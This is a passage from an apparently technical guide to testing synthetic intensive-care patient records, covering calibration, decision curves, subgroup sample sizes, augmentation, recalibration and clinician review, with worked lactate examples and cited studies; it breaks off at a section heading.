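The model trained on real patients also needs checking, because a flexible model can overfit and make predictions that are too extreme. In that case, a calibration slope of 0.8 for the model trained on synthetic records may be no worse than the slope for the model trained on real patients.

### When the link is too weak

In the lactate cohort, 30% of the 200 patients with high lactate die, compared with 5% of the other 800. Suppose a generator weakens this association, producing rates of 14% and 9%, and a downstream model learns those rates exactly.

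| Group | Real patients | Real deaths | Risk from real-trained model | Risk from synthetic-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 200 | 60 | 30% | 14% |
| Lower lactate | 800 | 40 | 5% | 9% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |

Both models rank high-lactate patients above the rest, so both have an AUROC of 0.72 and the TSTR gap is zero. The average predicted risk is also right, so the calibration intercept is 0. Only the slope reveals the fault. The real log-odds of the two groups differ by 2.10 and the predicted ones by 0.50, which gives a slope of 2.10/0.50, or about 4.2. (The α from the two-number fit would be 6.8, which someone could mistake for a huge underestimate of the average risk.)

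Whether the fault matters depends on the alarm threshold:

| Alarm threshold | Patients flagged by real-trained model | Patients flagged by synthetic-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 200, including 60 who die | All 1,000 |
| 12% | 200, including 60 who die | The same 200 |
| 20% | 200, including 60 who die | None |

At 20%, the real-trained model flags the patients who account for 60% of deaths, while the synthetic-trained model never raises an alarm. Decision curve analysis turns this difference into a score called net benefit. For a threshold *t*, it is

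net benefit = [true alarms − false alarms × *t*/(1 − *t*)] / patients

At a threshold of 20%, net benefit is the number of true alarms minus a quarter of the number of false alarms. The model trained on real records has 60 true alarms and 140 false alarms per 1,000 patients, so its net benefit is 25 per 1,000. The model trained on synthetic records has a net benefit of zero, the same as having no model.

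The fault is harder to see in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The real-trained model scores 0.080 and the synthetic-trained one 0.086. A model that predicts 10% for everyone scores 0.090, so the real-trained model improves on it by 0.010 and the synthetic-trained one by only 0.004. Testers should report that constant prediction as a baseline, because without it the difference between the two models looks small.

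In *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints* (2025), survival models trained on records from two of the generators ranked real trial patients well but had poorer calibration. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), medical image classifiers trained on synthetic images were better calibrated than those trained on real images for pneumonia and kidney stones, but tended to overestimate risk on other tasks.

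Many tests of synthetic records would miss such errors. For example, Yang and colleagues list six scores for their models that predict death on ECMO, but none of the scores directly measures calibration.

### Good on average, wrong within groups

A model can be well calibrated overall because its errors in different groups cancel out. Kuo and colleagues give a detailed example in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*. Their simulated cohort came from a model with known links between the variables, and 4% of the adults had a cardiovascular event within five years. The records had one row per person and no time series, so the numbers may not apply to intensive care.

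Kuo and colleagues fitted a survival model to the records from each of their four generators and checked its predictions against the original cohort, overall and within five groups defined by social disadvantage. The table also includes hazard ratios, the factors by which a characteristic multiplies the event rate at any moment. HbA1c measures long-term blood sugar.

| Training data | Slope error within the five groups | Hazard ratio, former smoker | Hazard ratio, HbA1c |
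|---|---|---|---|
| Original cohort | 0.04–0.08 | 1.44 | 2.00 |
| WGAN-GP (a GAN) | 0.15–0.35 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| GAN with variational autoencoder | 0.58–0.99 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Diffusion | 0.22–0.80 | 23.68 | 0.50 |
| Masked model | 0.04–0.45 | 1.31 | 2.08 |

Over the whole cohort, the model trained on WGAN-GP's records had a slope error of 0.048, slightly lower than the 0.065 for the model trained on the original records. But its slope error was at least 0.15 in every group. It also associated having smoked with lower risk, although smoking raised the event rate by 44%.

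The hazard ratios for social disadvantage suggest how the errors cancelled out. The second least disadvantaged group had almost the same event rate as the least disadvantaged group in the original data (hazard ratio 1.03), but about half the rate in WGAN-GP's data (0.54). The middle group's ratio fell from 1.17 to 0.63. The model therefore probably predicted risks that were too low for these two groups and too high for the others.

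The generators also differed in how well they preserved the links between variables. Kuo and colleagues counted the pairs of variables whose link was missing, added or reversed compared with the graph recovered from the original data. The median over 20 runs was 16 for the masked model, 18 for WGAN-GP, 26 for the GAN with an autoencoder and 32 for diffusion. Even the masked model's graph, which typically contained 92% of the original links, had more false links than true ones. The masked model preserved the links best but did not have the best overall calibration.

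Their slope error also differs from the calibration slope described above. They sort people into 20 groups by predicted risk, fit a straight line through the origin to the observed and predicted rates, and measure how far its gradient is from 1. Because the line must pass through zero, the error mainly shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. In the weakened lactate example, it would be only about 0.15 even though the logistic slope is 4.2, so a small error does not rule out a weakened link.

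### Rare outcomes

For a rare outcome, the tester should compare the AUPRC of the real-trained and synthetic-trained models on the same patients. AUPRC values from groups with different outcome rates are not comparable, because the AUPRC of random guessing is about equal to the outcome rate. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) used heart failure data from MIMIC-IV in which 5% of Black patients died in hospital, compared with 17% of patients whose ethnicity was unknown or in none of the listed groups. Random guessing would have an AUPRC of about 0.05 in the first group and 0.17 in the second.

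Sensitivity at a fixed alarm rate is easier to relate to work on the ward. If staff can respond to alarms for 10% of patients, the tester flags the 10% with the highest predicted risks and calculates what share of all deaths occurred in that group. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) gives figures for models trained on real intensive-care records. In MIMIC-IV, flagging 10% of stays caught 44% to 50% of deaths, and 62% to 67% of alarms were correct. In eICU, the same alarm rate caught 40% of deaths, and 48% of alarms were correct.

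The proportion of correct alarms falls quickly as outcomes become rarer. If 1% of patients have the outcome, and a model flags 10% of all patients and catches half the cases, 19 of every 20 alarms are false.

Sensitivity at a fixed alarm rate depends only on the ranking, while sensitivity at a fixed risk threshold also depends on calibration. Reporting both helps to show whether a fault lies in the ranking or the calibration. In the weakened lactate example, the two models rank patients the same way but give them different risks. Flagging the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk therefore catches 60% of deaths with either model, but a 20% risk threshold catches 60% with one and none with the other.

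A badly chosen threshold can make a useful model look useless. Kumar and Rose trained models on heart failure admissions to Stanford's hospitals in 2016–2019 and tested them on admissions in 2021–2024. Without augmentation, the models had better AUROCs than an established risk equation, but at thresholds chosen to maximise accuracy they identified fewer than 5% of deaths. Because only about 5% of patients died, a model that never predicts death is about 95% accurate, so maximising accuracy favours very high thresholds. The choice of threshold may therefore explain most of the low sensitivity. A lower threshold would identify more deaths but also raise more false alarms.

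Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, can mislead in the opposite direction. In *Cardiac mortality prediction in patients undergoing PCI* (2025), a study of patients having a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries, models trained without synthetic data had a precision of 1 but very low sensitivity, meaning they raised no false alarms but missed most of the deaths.

### How many events a subgroup needs

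The precision of these checks depends mostly on how many patients had the outcome, not on the total number of patients. The table shows approximate 95% intervals for a well-calibrated model in groups with the same mix of patients as the lactate cohort.

| Deaths in the group | Patients in the group | Interval for a slope of 1 | Interval for a sensitivity of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 26% to 88% |
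| 50 | 500 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 45% to 74% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.85 to 1.15 | 53% to 67% |

With ten deaths, a tester could detect a calibration slope as bad as 4.2 but not one of 1.5. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a calibration curve. For smaller samples, they consider it defensible to report only the slope and intercept.

Few subgroups in intensive care reach 200 deaths. If 8% of patients die, a test set of 5,000 has 400 deaths, but a group that makes up 3% of patients has only about 12. Getting 200 deaths in that group would take more than 80,000 test patients, more than all the intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. Synthetic test patients, which Ibrahim and colleagues propose for small subgroups, can't solve this problem. If the same generator supplied the training and test patients, both would contain its weakened risks,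 and the model would look well calibrated.

Calibration estimates from small test sets can be uncertain. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* had 160 test patients, 23 of whom developed gestational diabetes, and reported a calibration slope of 0.56, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.09. The paper also says its intercept of −1.83 shows that predicted risks were too low, but a negative intercept means they were too high.

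Testers should publish the number of events beside every subgroup score. If a group has too few events for a useful uncertainty interval, they should report its calibration as unknown. Combining similar groups can help, but testers need to choose the combinations before seeing the scores.

### Generating more patients from small groups

A conditional generator can produce extra synthetic patients with a chosen characteristic, which might help a downstream model learn about groups that are rare in the real data. The main intensive-care example is HealthGen, a variational autoencoder trained on MIMIC-III (Bing, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022, *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations*). The cohort had 34,472 patients with 104 measured variables.

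HealthGen starts from a patient's fixed attributes and outcome. It first generates the pattern of missing values in one step, then the measurements in sequence. Bing and colleagues' 2022 preprint shows why the pattern is worth generating separately. In a reduced version of the dataset, a model given only which values were missing predicted ventilation with an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.811 for one also given the measurements.

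The downstream model used six hours of data to predict whether a patient would receive a treatment in a four-hour window that began two hours after the data ended. The gap made it harder for the model to succeed just by detecting treatment that was already under way. The table compares HealthGen with the best of three other generators on each task.

| Treatment | Share of patients | AUROC, real training data | AUROC, HealthGen | AUROC, best other generator |
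|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 12.0% | 0.809 | 0.769 | 0.639 |
| Vasopressors | 10.3% | 0.801 | 0.722 | 0.703 |
| Colloid fluids | 0.95% | 0.751 | 0.664 | 0.661 |
| Crystalloid fluids | 9.6% | 0.613 | 0.574 | 0.562 |
| Non-invasive ventilation | 37.7% | 0.634 | 0.567 | 0.553 |

HealthGen's data came closest to real data on every task, though its lead over the other generators was negligible for colloid fluids. That task had the rarest outcome and HealthGen's largest gap from real data, 0.087. As in the test by Hyland and colleagues, every generator received the real outcome labels, so the synthetic outcome rates matched the real ones by design.

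They then added synthetic patients to the real training data until every type of health insurance was equally common. For colloid fluids, the model's AUROC among patients with government insurance had been below 0.5, worse than random guessing. It rose significantly after the synthetic patients were added, and no other insurance group's AUROC fell.

That result is based on very few patients. The cohort had 1,050 patients with government insurance. If they received colloid fluids at the same rate as everyone else, about ten received them, and only one or two of those ten would be in the 15% of patients held out for testing. With only one such patient, the AUROC depends entirely on where that patient ranks among the others. The significance test does not remove this problem, because its repeated samples came from the synthetic training data, not from the test patients.

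Augmentation also raised the scores for the two smallest insurance groups when the model predicted vasopressor use. This is better evidence because, by the same calculation, about 16 test patients with government insurance and seven self-paying patients received the drugs. However, Bing and colleagues did not compare HealthGen with repeating the real patients from small groups. They also warn that augmentation helps only if the small group's score is well below the others' and the model already predicts reasonably well for the other groups.

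Kumar and Rose compared CTGAN with three simpler ways to balance ethnic groups in data on heart failure patients, using one row per admission. The simpler methods were giving small groups more weight, repeating their records, and adding synthetic patients from SMOTE. None of the four methods consistently raised AUROC within groups, and some lowered it. With a fixed 50% threshold, CTGAN raised sensitivity by 4 to 13 percentage points for some groups, but the gain disappeared with thresholds tuned for accuracy. Since AUROC did not consistently improve, the gain may reflect higher predicted risks instead of better ranking.

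MIMIC-IV had 29,614 heart failure admissions of white patients but only 45 of Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients, the smallest group. About six of those 45 ended in death. To balance the groups, the generator had to create more than 600 synthetic admissions for every real one in the smallest group.

Kumar and Rose's simulations help explain when balancing can work. When measurements had the same relation to the outcome in both groups, every augmentation method only added noise, because the model could already learn that relation from the large group. When the relation differed, weighting, repetition and SMOTE improved AUROC for the small group, while CTGAN helped much less. But a relation specific to the small group is also the hardest thing for a generator to learn from a few patients.

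Augmentation can also target calibration directly. In *Attention-Based Synthetic Data Generation for Calibration-Enhanced Survival Analysis*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2025) added synthetic patients to a kidney disease dataset and reported that calibration error fell by 15% overall and by an average of 9% across ten subgroups. About 56 of the dataset's 491 patients developed the outcome, so the subgroup result is very uncertain.

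### Repairing a model with a few real patients

A hospital that receives a model trained on synthetic records may have a small number of its own patients to adjust it with. Recalibration estimates α and β on those patients and uses them to correct every prediction. In the weakened lactate example, the correction is

new log-odds = 6.8 + 4.2 × old log-odds

This changes 14% back to 30% and 9% back to 5%. The model trained on synthetic records then flags the same patients as the model trained on real records at every threshold.

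The repair is imprecise if the sample of real patients is small. In a sample of 200, about 40 would have high lactate and 12 of those would die, so the estimate of their risk could plausibly range from 17% to 47%. The hospital must also keep all 200 patients out of the final test.

Correcting some errors takes less data. Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of deaths and survivors when the real death rate is 10%. This multiplies the odds of death by nine, so a patient with a real risk of 5% gets a prediction of about 32%. The hospital can correct every prediction by subtracting ln 9, or about 2.2, from its log-odds, and needs to know only the real death rate to do so.

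Recalibration with a positive β keeps patients in the same order, so it can't correct a wrong ranking or change AUROC. If the generator assigned deaths at random, the model would predict about 10% for everyone, leaving no differences between patients for recalibration to widen. Recalibration also can't correct the effect of a single feature. If two people differ only in that one used to smoke, a model trained on WGAN-GP's records would give the former smoker the lower risk before and after recalibration.

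Applying one recalibration to all patients also fails when groups need different corrections. Raising everyone's predicted risks to correct underestimates in one group would worsen predictions for a group whose risks are already overestimated. Recalibrating each group separately would solve this, but each group would need enough events.

Recalibrating a model's risk estimates at one hospital may not correct them at another. *Variable-aware representation* describes mortality models that overestimated risk because their training gave deaths and survivors equal weight. After recalibration on MIMIC-IV patients, the event-graph models had calibration slopes of 0.90 to 0.98 on other MIMIC-IV patients. With the same recalibration, the slope was 0.72 in eICU, although the average predicted risk was nearly right.

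With enough real patients, the hospital can re-estimate all the model's coefficients, which can also correct the weights of individual features. Van Calster and colleagues describe a heart disease model that had a slope of 0.63 at an Austrian hospital. Its calibration improved after such a refit, using data from 4,888 patients. A hospital with enough data for this refit may no longer need the synthetic records, so the tester should also train a model from scratch on the real patients used for the repair and check whether the repaired model predicts better.

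## Review by clinicians and rules of physiology

Calibration slopes and prediction scores are averages over many patients, so they may hardly change if one synthetic record in fifty is nonsense. Clinical review looks at records individually. A computer first checks every record against rules about what is impossible or contradictory, and clinicians then read a sample and judge whether the course of the illness and its treatment make sense.

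### Rules a computer can check

| What the rule covers | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| One value | An oxygen saturation of 104% |
| Several values at the same time | Diastolic blood pressure above systolic, or ventilator settings for a patient without a ventilator |
| Order of events | A heart rate measured after the patient's death |
| A physiological equation | A blood pH that does not fit the carbon dioxide and bicarbonate levels |

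Real records break such rules too, because sensors slip and staff make typing errors. The tester should therefore run each rule on real patients as well and compare the two violation rates. *EHR2Path* (2025), which presents a model that continues a patient's record from its earlier part, reports this comparison for intensive care:

| Check | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs out of range | 0.28% | 1.69% |
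| Vital signs that jump too far in one step | 0.08% | 0.98% |
| Contradictory blood pressures | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| Unusually many changes of medication | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The generated vital signs broke the rules of physiology less often than the real ones, which isn't necessarily an advantage. Some extreme values are errors, but others come from the sickest patients, and a generator that leaves out both will easily pass a check against those rules. The generated medication records, by contrast, contained too many changes.

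Equations allow a finer check. Yang and colleagues used three of them on their ECMO data, including the one that links blood pH to bicarbonate (in mmol/L) and carbon dioxide pressure (in mmHg):

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀[bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure)]

With a bicarbonate of 24 and a carbon dioxide pressure of 40, the pH should be 7.40. If a synthetic patient has a carbon dioxide pressure of 80 and the same bicarbonate, the pH should be 7.10, so a recorded value of 7.40 is 0.30 too high.

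In the real records, the average error was 0.083, almost the width of the normal range for blood pH (7.35 to 7.45). Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to sensor faults, preprocessing and recording delays. They also took medians over four-hour windows and filled gaps with earlier values, so the numbers in one row could come from different blood samples. A test that required a perfect fit would therefore reject many real records. The best generator on this equation had an error of 0.087, and CTGAN had 0.113. On the other two equations, several generators fitted better than the real data did.

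Softer rules can cover the usual order of events. In *Organ-Agents*, Chang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) simulated intensive-care patients with a separate language model for each organ system. They checked whether the simulation reproduced a chain in which blood pressure falls, creatinine and potassium rise, the heart slows and blood pressure falls further. It reproduced the order with an accuracy of 0.86 in 100 patients. But they had selected patients whose real records followed much of the chain, so the check can't show whether the system also produces the chain in patients who never had it.

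Rules can also help to compare generators. *Generating Synthetic Intensive Care Unit Patient Records* (Chouaki, Delezoide and colleagues, January 2026) describes a language model that writes patient profiles as structured text, which a program converts into a table. A second model, trained only on real records, scores each profile for realism and selects which to keep. The evaluation used about 40,000 MIMIC-III patients and 20 variables, and checked medical consistency with rules instead of a panel of clinicians.

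The filtered records had none of the medically implausible cases that the checks found in GAN output. When tested on real patients, prediction models trained on the filtered records performed comparably to models trained on real patients. But a filter like this could discard rare patients along with impossible ones. Comparing the death rate and the size of small subgroups before and after filtering can help reveal such losses.

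A record can pass a range check and still make no clinical sense. For one patient who was recovering and might soon come off ECMO, the language model in Yang and colleagues' system set a target for mean arterial pressure that fell from 40 to 20 mmHg. The range check missed this, although it flagged other requests, including one for a creatinine of 150 mg/dL when the limit was 20. An intensive-care doctor would recognise a pressure of 20 mmHg as a sign of imminent death. A clinician therefore has to confirm the targets before the system generates anything.

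### How clinicians review records

As Miletic and Sariyar found, assessments of clinical realism often lack a structured or reproducible protocol. One well-defined design is blinded sorting, in which people do the job of the real-or-synthetic classifier:

1. Choose equal numbers of real and synthetic records, matched on features such as age, sex and length of stay.
2. Put them all in the same format.
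3. Show them to each reviewer in a different random order, without revealing how many are real.
4. Ask the reviewer to label each record as real or synthetic, give a confidence level and note the reason.
5. Compare the share of correct labels with 50%.

In a plausibility rating, reviewers score each record on a scale. Weldon, Ward and Brophy (2021), in *Generation of Synthetic Electronic Health Records Using a Federated GAN*, used six categories from "highly plausible" to "highly implausible", with no middle category so that reviewers had to decide. They also asked reviewers to ignore how rare a patient was, since a rare patient can be real.

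Clinicians' ratings of synthetic records are also hard to interpret without ratings of real ones. In *Patient-Zero* (2025), four physicians judged written patient records. They took the synthetic records for human-written in 60.7% of judgments and the real ones in 75.0%. They also rated the synthetic records as more complete than the real ones. Real charts have gaps and mistakes, and a reviewer who expects a tidy record may take these for signs that a chart is synthetic.

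Testers can add the third design, structured comments, to either of the others. For each suspicious record, the reviewer notes which variable looks wrong, when, and why. For *GenECG*, a dataset of synthetic heart tracings, developers used reviewers' comments to improve the images between rounds of sorting. Each reviewer took part in only one round, to avoid bias.

Reviewers should know the kind of patient they are judging. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, rated 22 pairs as "comparable", mostly in cases outside gastroenterology. For intensive care, a panel should include nurses as well as doctors, because nurses record many of the measurements and may notice a measurement schedule that no unit would follow.

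### Displaying the record

The display should resemble a bedside chart, with vital signs, laboratory results and treatments on one time axis, so that reviewers can see whether a vasopressor started before or after blood pressure fell. It should mark each measurement at its actual time and leave gaps visible, because a smooth line through three lactate results hides when staff ordered the tests.

Formatting can also reveal which records are synthetic. If synthetic heart rates have four decimal places and real ones have none, reviewers can tell them apart without medical knowledge. The tester should round both the same way but leave clinical faults visible.

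Misleading diagnosis labels can make real patients look wrong. Weldon and colleagues grouped MIMIC-III diagnoses by the first three digits of their codes and named each group after one specific disease. Code 286, which covers clotting disorders in general, appeared as "Congenital factor VIII disorder", or haemophilia. Most intensive-care patients with a clotting disorder don't have haemophilia, so labels like this could make real and synthetic patients look equally odd.

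### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who guess will agree on some records by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers each call half of 100 records real and give the same label to 70 of them. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.40. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two reviewers.

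Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. If two reviewers each call 95 of 100 records real and agree on 90, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is about −0.05. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, would be 0.89. *Think Like a Doctor* had this problem, with a kappa of −0.06 despite substantial raw agreement, and also reported AC1. A study should report the raw agreement and the number of records with each label alongside either measure.

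The ECMO study shows why raw agreement isn't enough. Four critical-care clinicians rated trajectories for ten scenarios, such as severe lung injury or falling platelets, by answering five questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Clinical plausibility averaged 4.10, and pairs of clinicians gave it the same score 52% of the time. The published average and spread fit 5 threes, 26 fours and 9 fives. With those scores, chance would produce 49% agreement, so kappa would be only about 0.05.

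Agreement was lowest, at 38%, on whether all the values were physiologically possible, which is the question a computer could answer most consistently. Because agreement was low, the ratings can't reliably show which of the ten scenarios the generator handled best, though the average scores may still be right.

### How many records to review

A reviewer who guesses on 100 records, half of them real, will get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time. A score of 58 is therefore weak evidence either way on whether anyone can tell real records from synthetic ones, since even a reviewer with a true accuracy of 60% would score above 60 less than half the time. To support a claim that reviewers can't tell them apart, the whole confidence interval for accuracy should lie below a limit set in advance, such as 60%, as with the TSTR gap.

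Finding a rare defect takes more records. If 2% of synthetic records have a certain fault, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that figure must be 0.05 or less:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3

So the reviewers need 149 synthetic records. If they recognise the fault only half the time, they need 299. Reviewing 149 records at five minutes each takes more than 12 hours, while a computer can check every record for a known fault in seconds.

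### What reviewers have found

The best-known early review comes from *Generating Multi-label Discrete Patient Records using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), which introduced medGAN. A specialist in internal medicine scored 50 real and 50 synthetic records from 1 to 10. Each record listed how often each diagnosis, drug and procedure occurred, and the real records came from a heart failure study, not intensive care. Real and synthetic records generally received similar scores, except for a few synthetic records that stood out. Some of these lacked appropriate medication, as some real records did, and others combined male and female conditions, such as prostate cancer and menopausal disorders.

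In 2021, Weldon and colleagues had a critical-care doctor, a critical-care nurse and a pathologist rate the plausibility of intensive-care diagnoses for 20 real patients and 40 synthetic ones. Half of the synthetic patients came from a GAN trained on all the data together and half from one trained across two separate datasets. Plausibility did not differ significantly among the three groups. However, the researchers saw signs of mode collapse because certain types of patient appeared often, a pattern that is hard to notice in 40 records that each look reasonable.

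Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, ran a blinded test of whether physicians could tell real written charts from synthetic ones. They converted five MIMIC-IV patients to the format of their synthetic charts and matched each with a synthetic patient. Ten physicians labelled all ten charts as real or synthetic and were right 53% of the time (95% interval 43% to 63%). Fleiss' kappa was −0.05, so the physicians apparently shared no clue, whether accurate or misleading. Lopsided labels don't explain the low kappa, because the physicians called 49% of charts real.

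The best physician got nine out of ten right, but there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten people guessing at random would do as well. The 100 judgments also cover only five synthetic charts, so a fault present in 2% of synthetic charts would have about a 10% chance of appearing among them. To make the formats match, Park and colleagues removed the assessment and plan, where doctors explain their treatment decisions, from the real charts. This may have made it harder to tell real charts from synthetic ones.

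Two recent clinician reviews used intensive-care time series, but the reviewers rated only generated patients, so there are no scores for real patients to show whether the ratings are good. Fifteen critical-care physicians each reviewed 30 of Chang and colleagues' simulations and gave average scores of 3.9 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for physiological coherence. They noted that changes in some organ systems, such as the kidneys and liver, needed to be more closely coordinated to look plausible. In the ECMO study, average scores ranged from 3.68 for agreement with the requested scenario to 4.20 for physiological possibility.

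The ECMO reviewers also had little treatment data to judge. Their scenarios involved ventilator and ECMO management, but the 35 variables left out drugs and most machine settings. If a patient's oxygen level rose, a reviewer couldn't check whether someone had turned up the ventilator or ECMO machine.

### One record at a time

Even a perfect reviewer would miss some of the most damaging faults. In the weakened lactate example, 14% of patients with high lactate die instead of 30%. It is entirely plausible for any one of these patients to survive or die, so the fault shows only in the proportion who die. Among 149 records, about 30 would have high lactate, and about four of those patients would die instead of nine. A reviewer who reads the records one at a time is unlikely to notice the difference.

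Synthetic charts can look plausible to physicians without accurately representing a patient population. Park and colleagues built the charts in *Synthetic Hospital* from exam-style questions and other teaching material, not with a generator trained on real patients, and did not try to reproduce how common each disease is. Physicians still could not reliably distinguish these charts from real ones.

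*Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records* allows a direct comparison between clinicians' opinions and predictive performance. Five kidney specialists reviewed a mix of 25 real and synthetic profiles of patients with chronic kidney disease and scored how likely each was to be real. In a separate test, models trained on either real or synthetic data predicted which real patients had diabetes.

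| Source of the records | "Likely to be real" (1 to 5) | AUROC on real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 3.29 | 0.730 |
| Augmented TimeGAN | 3.70 | 0.615 |
| Original TimeGAN | 3.81 | 0.564 |
| TimeGAN with differential privacy | 4.35 | 0.549 |

The two rankings are in exactly opposite order. The specialists found the privacy-protected records the most convincing, but a model trained on them was barely better than guessing. They also rated those patients' trajectories as the most common, at 4.23 compared with 3.04 for real patients. Reviewers may find typical patients more convincing, which would favour a generator that leaves out unusual ones.

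The reversal could be partly luck. The published percentages suggest that only seven profiles were real, and the AUROC for real training data varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.117). The profiles did not show whether the patient had diabetes, so the specialists could not judge the link that the prediction model needed.

In one review, clinicians did judge a relationship between variables. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Deep Neural Networks Support Clinical Data Sharing* used data from SPRINT, a trial that compared standard and intensive treatment of high blood pressure. Three physicians rated 50 real and 50 synthetic participants almost equally for realism, at 5.26 and 5.18 out of 10. They also guessed which treatment each participant had received, and were right for 76.7% of real participants and 82.7% of synthetic ones. The link between treatment and blood pressure was therefore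 visible in the synthetic data.

The same design could work for deaths. The tester would hide the outcome and ask clinicians to rank patients by risk of death. If they ranked by lactate alone, their AUROC would be 0.72 on the real cohort and about 0.54 on the weakened one. But a prediction model trained on real patients can rank thousands of records, so this is rarely the best use of clinicians' time.

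### What clinicians can add

Clinicians are more useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to measure. The SPRINT reviewers looked for treatment that broke the trial's protocol, such as an extra blood-pressure drug for someone whose systolic pressure was already below 100 mmHg. Each value in such a record is possible on its own, and a few such records would barely change the distance between the real and synthetic distributions. In intensive care, a reviewer might notice that a vasopressor dose keeps rising after blood pressure has recovered, or that a ventilated patient never has a blood gas test.

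Once a clinician has described a fault, the tester can write a rule to detect it and count how many of the real and synthetic records contain it. For example, after medGAN's reviewer noticed male and female conditions in the same patient, a short program could have measured how often this happened. The count shows whether the fault is rare or common. If the developers then change the generator, new reviewers should examine a new sample, because the original reviewers already know what to look for.

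Clinicians should also help to choose the subgroups for the prediction and calibration tests, because they know in which patients the same measurement has a different meaning. For example, dialysis lowers creatinine without restoring kidney function, so a generator that associates low creatinine with healthy kidneys could give dialysis patients the wrong risk. Each of their records might look plausible, but a separate calibration check for patients on dialysis could reveal the error.

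## Why realistic records fail, and why poor ones can pass

A failed test seldom shows what went wrong. A TSTR gap of 0.05 can come from a generator that gives too little weight to the outcome, from too many features, or from noise added to protect privacy, and each needs a different fix. A score can also be good for the wrong reason, such as when the generator copies its training patients. Testers can often tell the causes apart because each affects some tests more than others.

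### Generators that neglect the outcome

Most generators learn to reproduce whole records, and the outcome is only one entry in each. They can lose the link between measurements and outcome even when a record has few entries. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with five variables: age, disease stage, a biomarker, treatment and death. They trained CTGAN on 200 separate samples of 5,000 patients. On average, the mean age in the synthetic data was within 1% of the true value and the death rate within about 5%. But the effect of age on death was 98% too small, and the effect of treatment had vanished. They had tuned CTGAN with a score that compares one variable at a time, and they suggest that this may have contributed. A developer can instead choose settings by their TSTR score on validation patients.

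Realism and prediction also came apart in a comparison on hospital visits. Shu, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records*, tested their own generator, EHRDiB, against eight others on data from MIMIC-IV and from Duke Health in North Carolina. The downstream models predicted ten diagnoses. Two of the competing generators show opposite failures:

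| Generator and data | Error in single variables | Real records with a similar synthetic one | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabDiff, Duke | Lowest of the eight | 32% | 0.376 |
| EMR-WGAN, MIMIC-IV | Second highest of the eight | 17% | 0.012 |

TabDiff's distributions were accurate, but models trained on its records could have averaged an AUROC of no more than 0.624. EMR-WGAN missed most kinds of patient, yet it had the smallest AUROC gap of the eight generators, though its AUPRC gap of 0.084 was less reassuring.

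One remedy is to bring the prediction task into the generation process. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TarDiff*, do this with a diffusion model in three steps:

1. Train a downstream model, such as a mortality model, on real patients.
2. Take a separate guidance set of real patients and compute the gradient of the model's loss on them, which shows how its parameters should change to predict their outcomes better.
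3. Generate each synthetic patient from noise as usual, but at every denoising step push the record towards values that would change the parameters in that direction if the model trained on it.

The push depends on a quantity called influence, which is proportional to

*g*(guidance patients) · *g*(synthetic patient)

where each *g* is a gradient of the loss. A large positive product means that training on the synthetic patient should also improve predictions for the guidance patients.

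Deng and colleagues tested TarDiff on hourly vital signs from 20,920 MIMIC-III patients and five-minute readings from 31,065 eICU patients. The tasks were to predict death in hospital and a stay of more than three days. BioDiffusion, in the table of AUROCs below, is a diffusion model that generates patients to match a given outcome but doesn't use the downstream task to guide generation.

| Training data | MIMIC-III, death | MIMIC-III, long stay | eICU, death | eICU, long stay |
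|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.635 | 0.628 | 0.687 | 0.662 |
| TarDiff | 0.637 | 0.580 | 0.631 | 0.618 |
| BioDiffusion | 0.534 | 0.491 | 0.587 | 0.532 |
| TimeGAN | 0.514 | 0.543 | 0.624 | 0.462 |

TarDiff beat the other generators on all four tasks and matched real data on one. That match is limited evidence of quality because the real data gave an AUROC of only 0.635, which is low for predicting death. Yèche and colleagues' mortality models reached about 0.90, although they had many more variables. For predicting deaths in eICU, TarDiff led TimeGAN by only 0.007.

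The comparison also shows that a single realism score can mislead. BioDiffusion's records for the MIMIC-III death task got 0.000 on Deng and colleagues' discriminative score, where 0 is ideal, yet a model trained on them barely beat guessing. Its records for the length-of-stay task, based on the same patients and vital signs, got 0.499, almost the worst possible. The classifier used to compute the score may have failed to learn anything on the death task.

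Guidance of this kind has two drawbacks. The records are tailored to one task, so a small TSTR gap for predicting death is weak evidence that they would work for predicting sepsis. The patients used for guidance also shape the synthetic data, so the tester can't use them in the final test.

### Rare deteriorations that disappear

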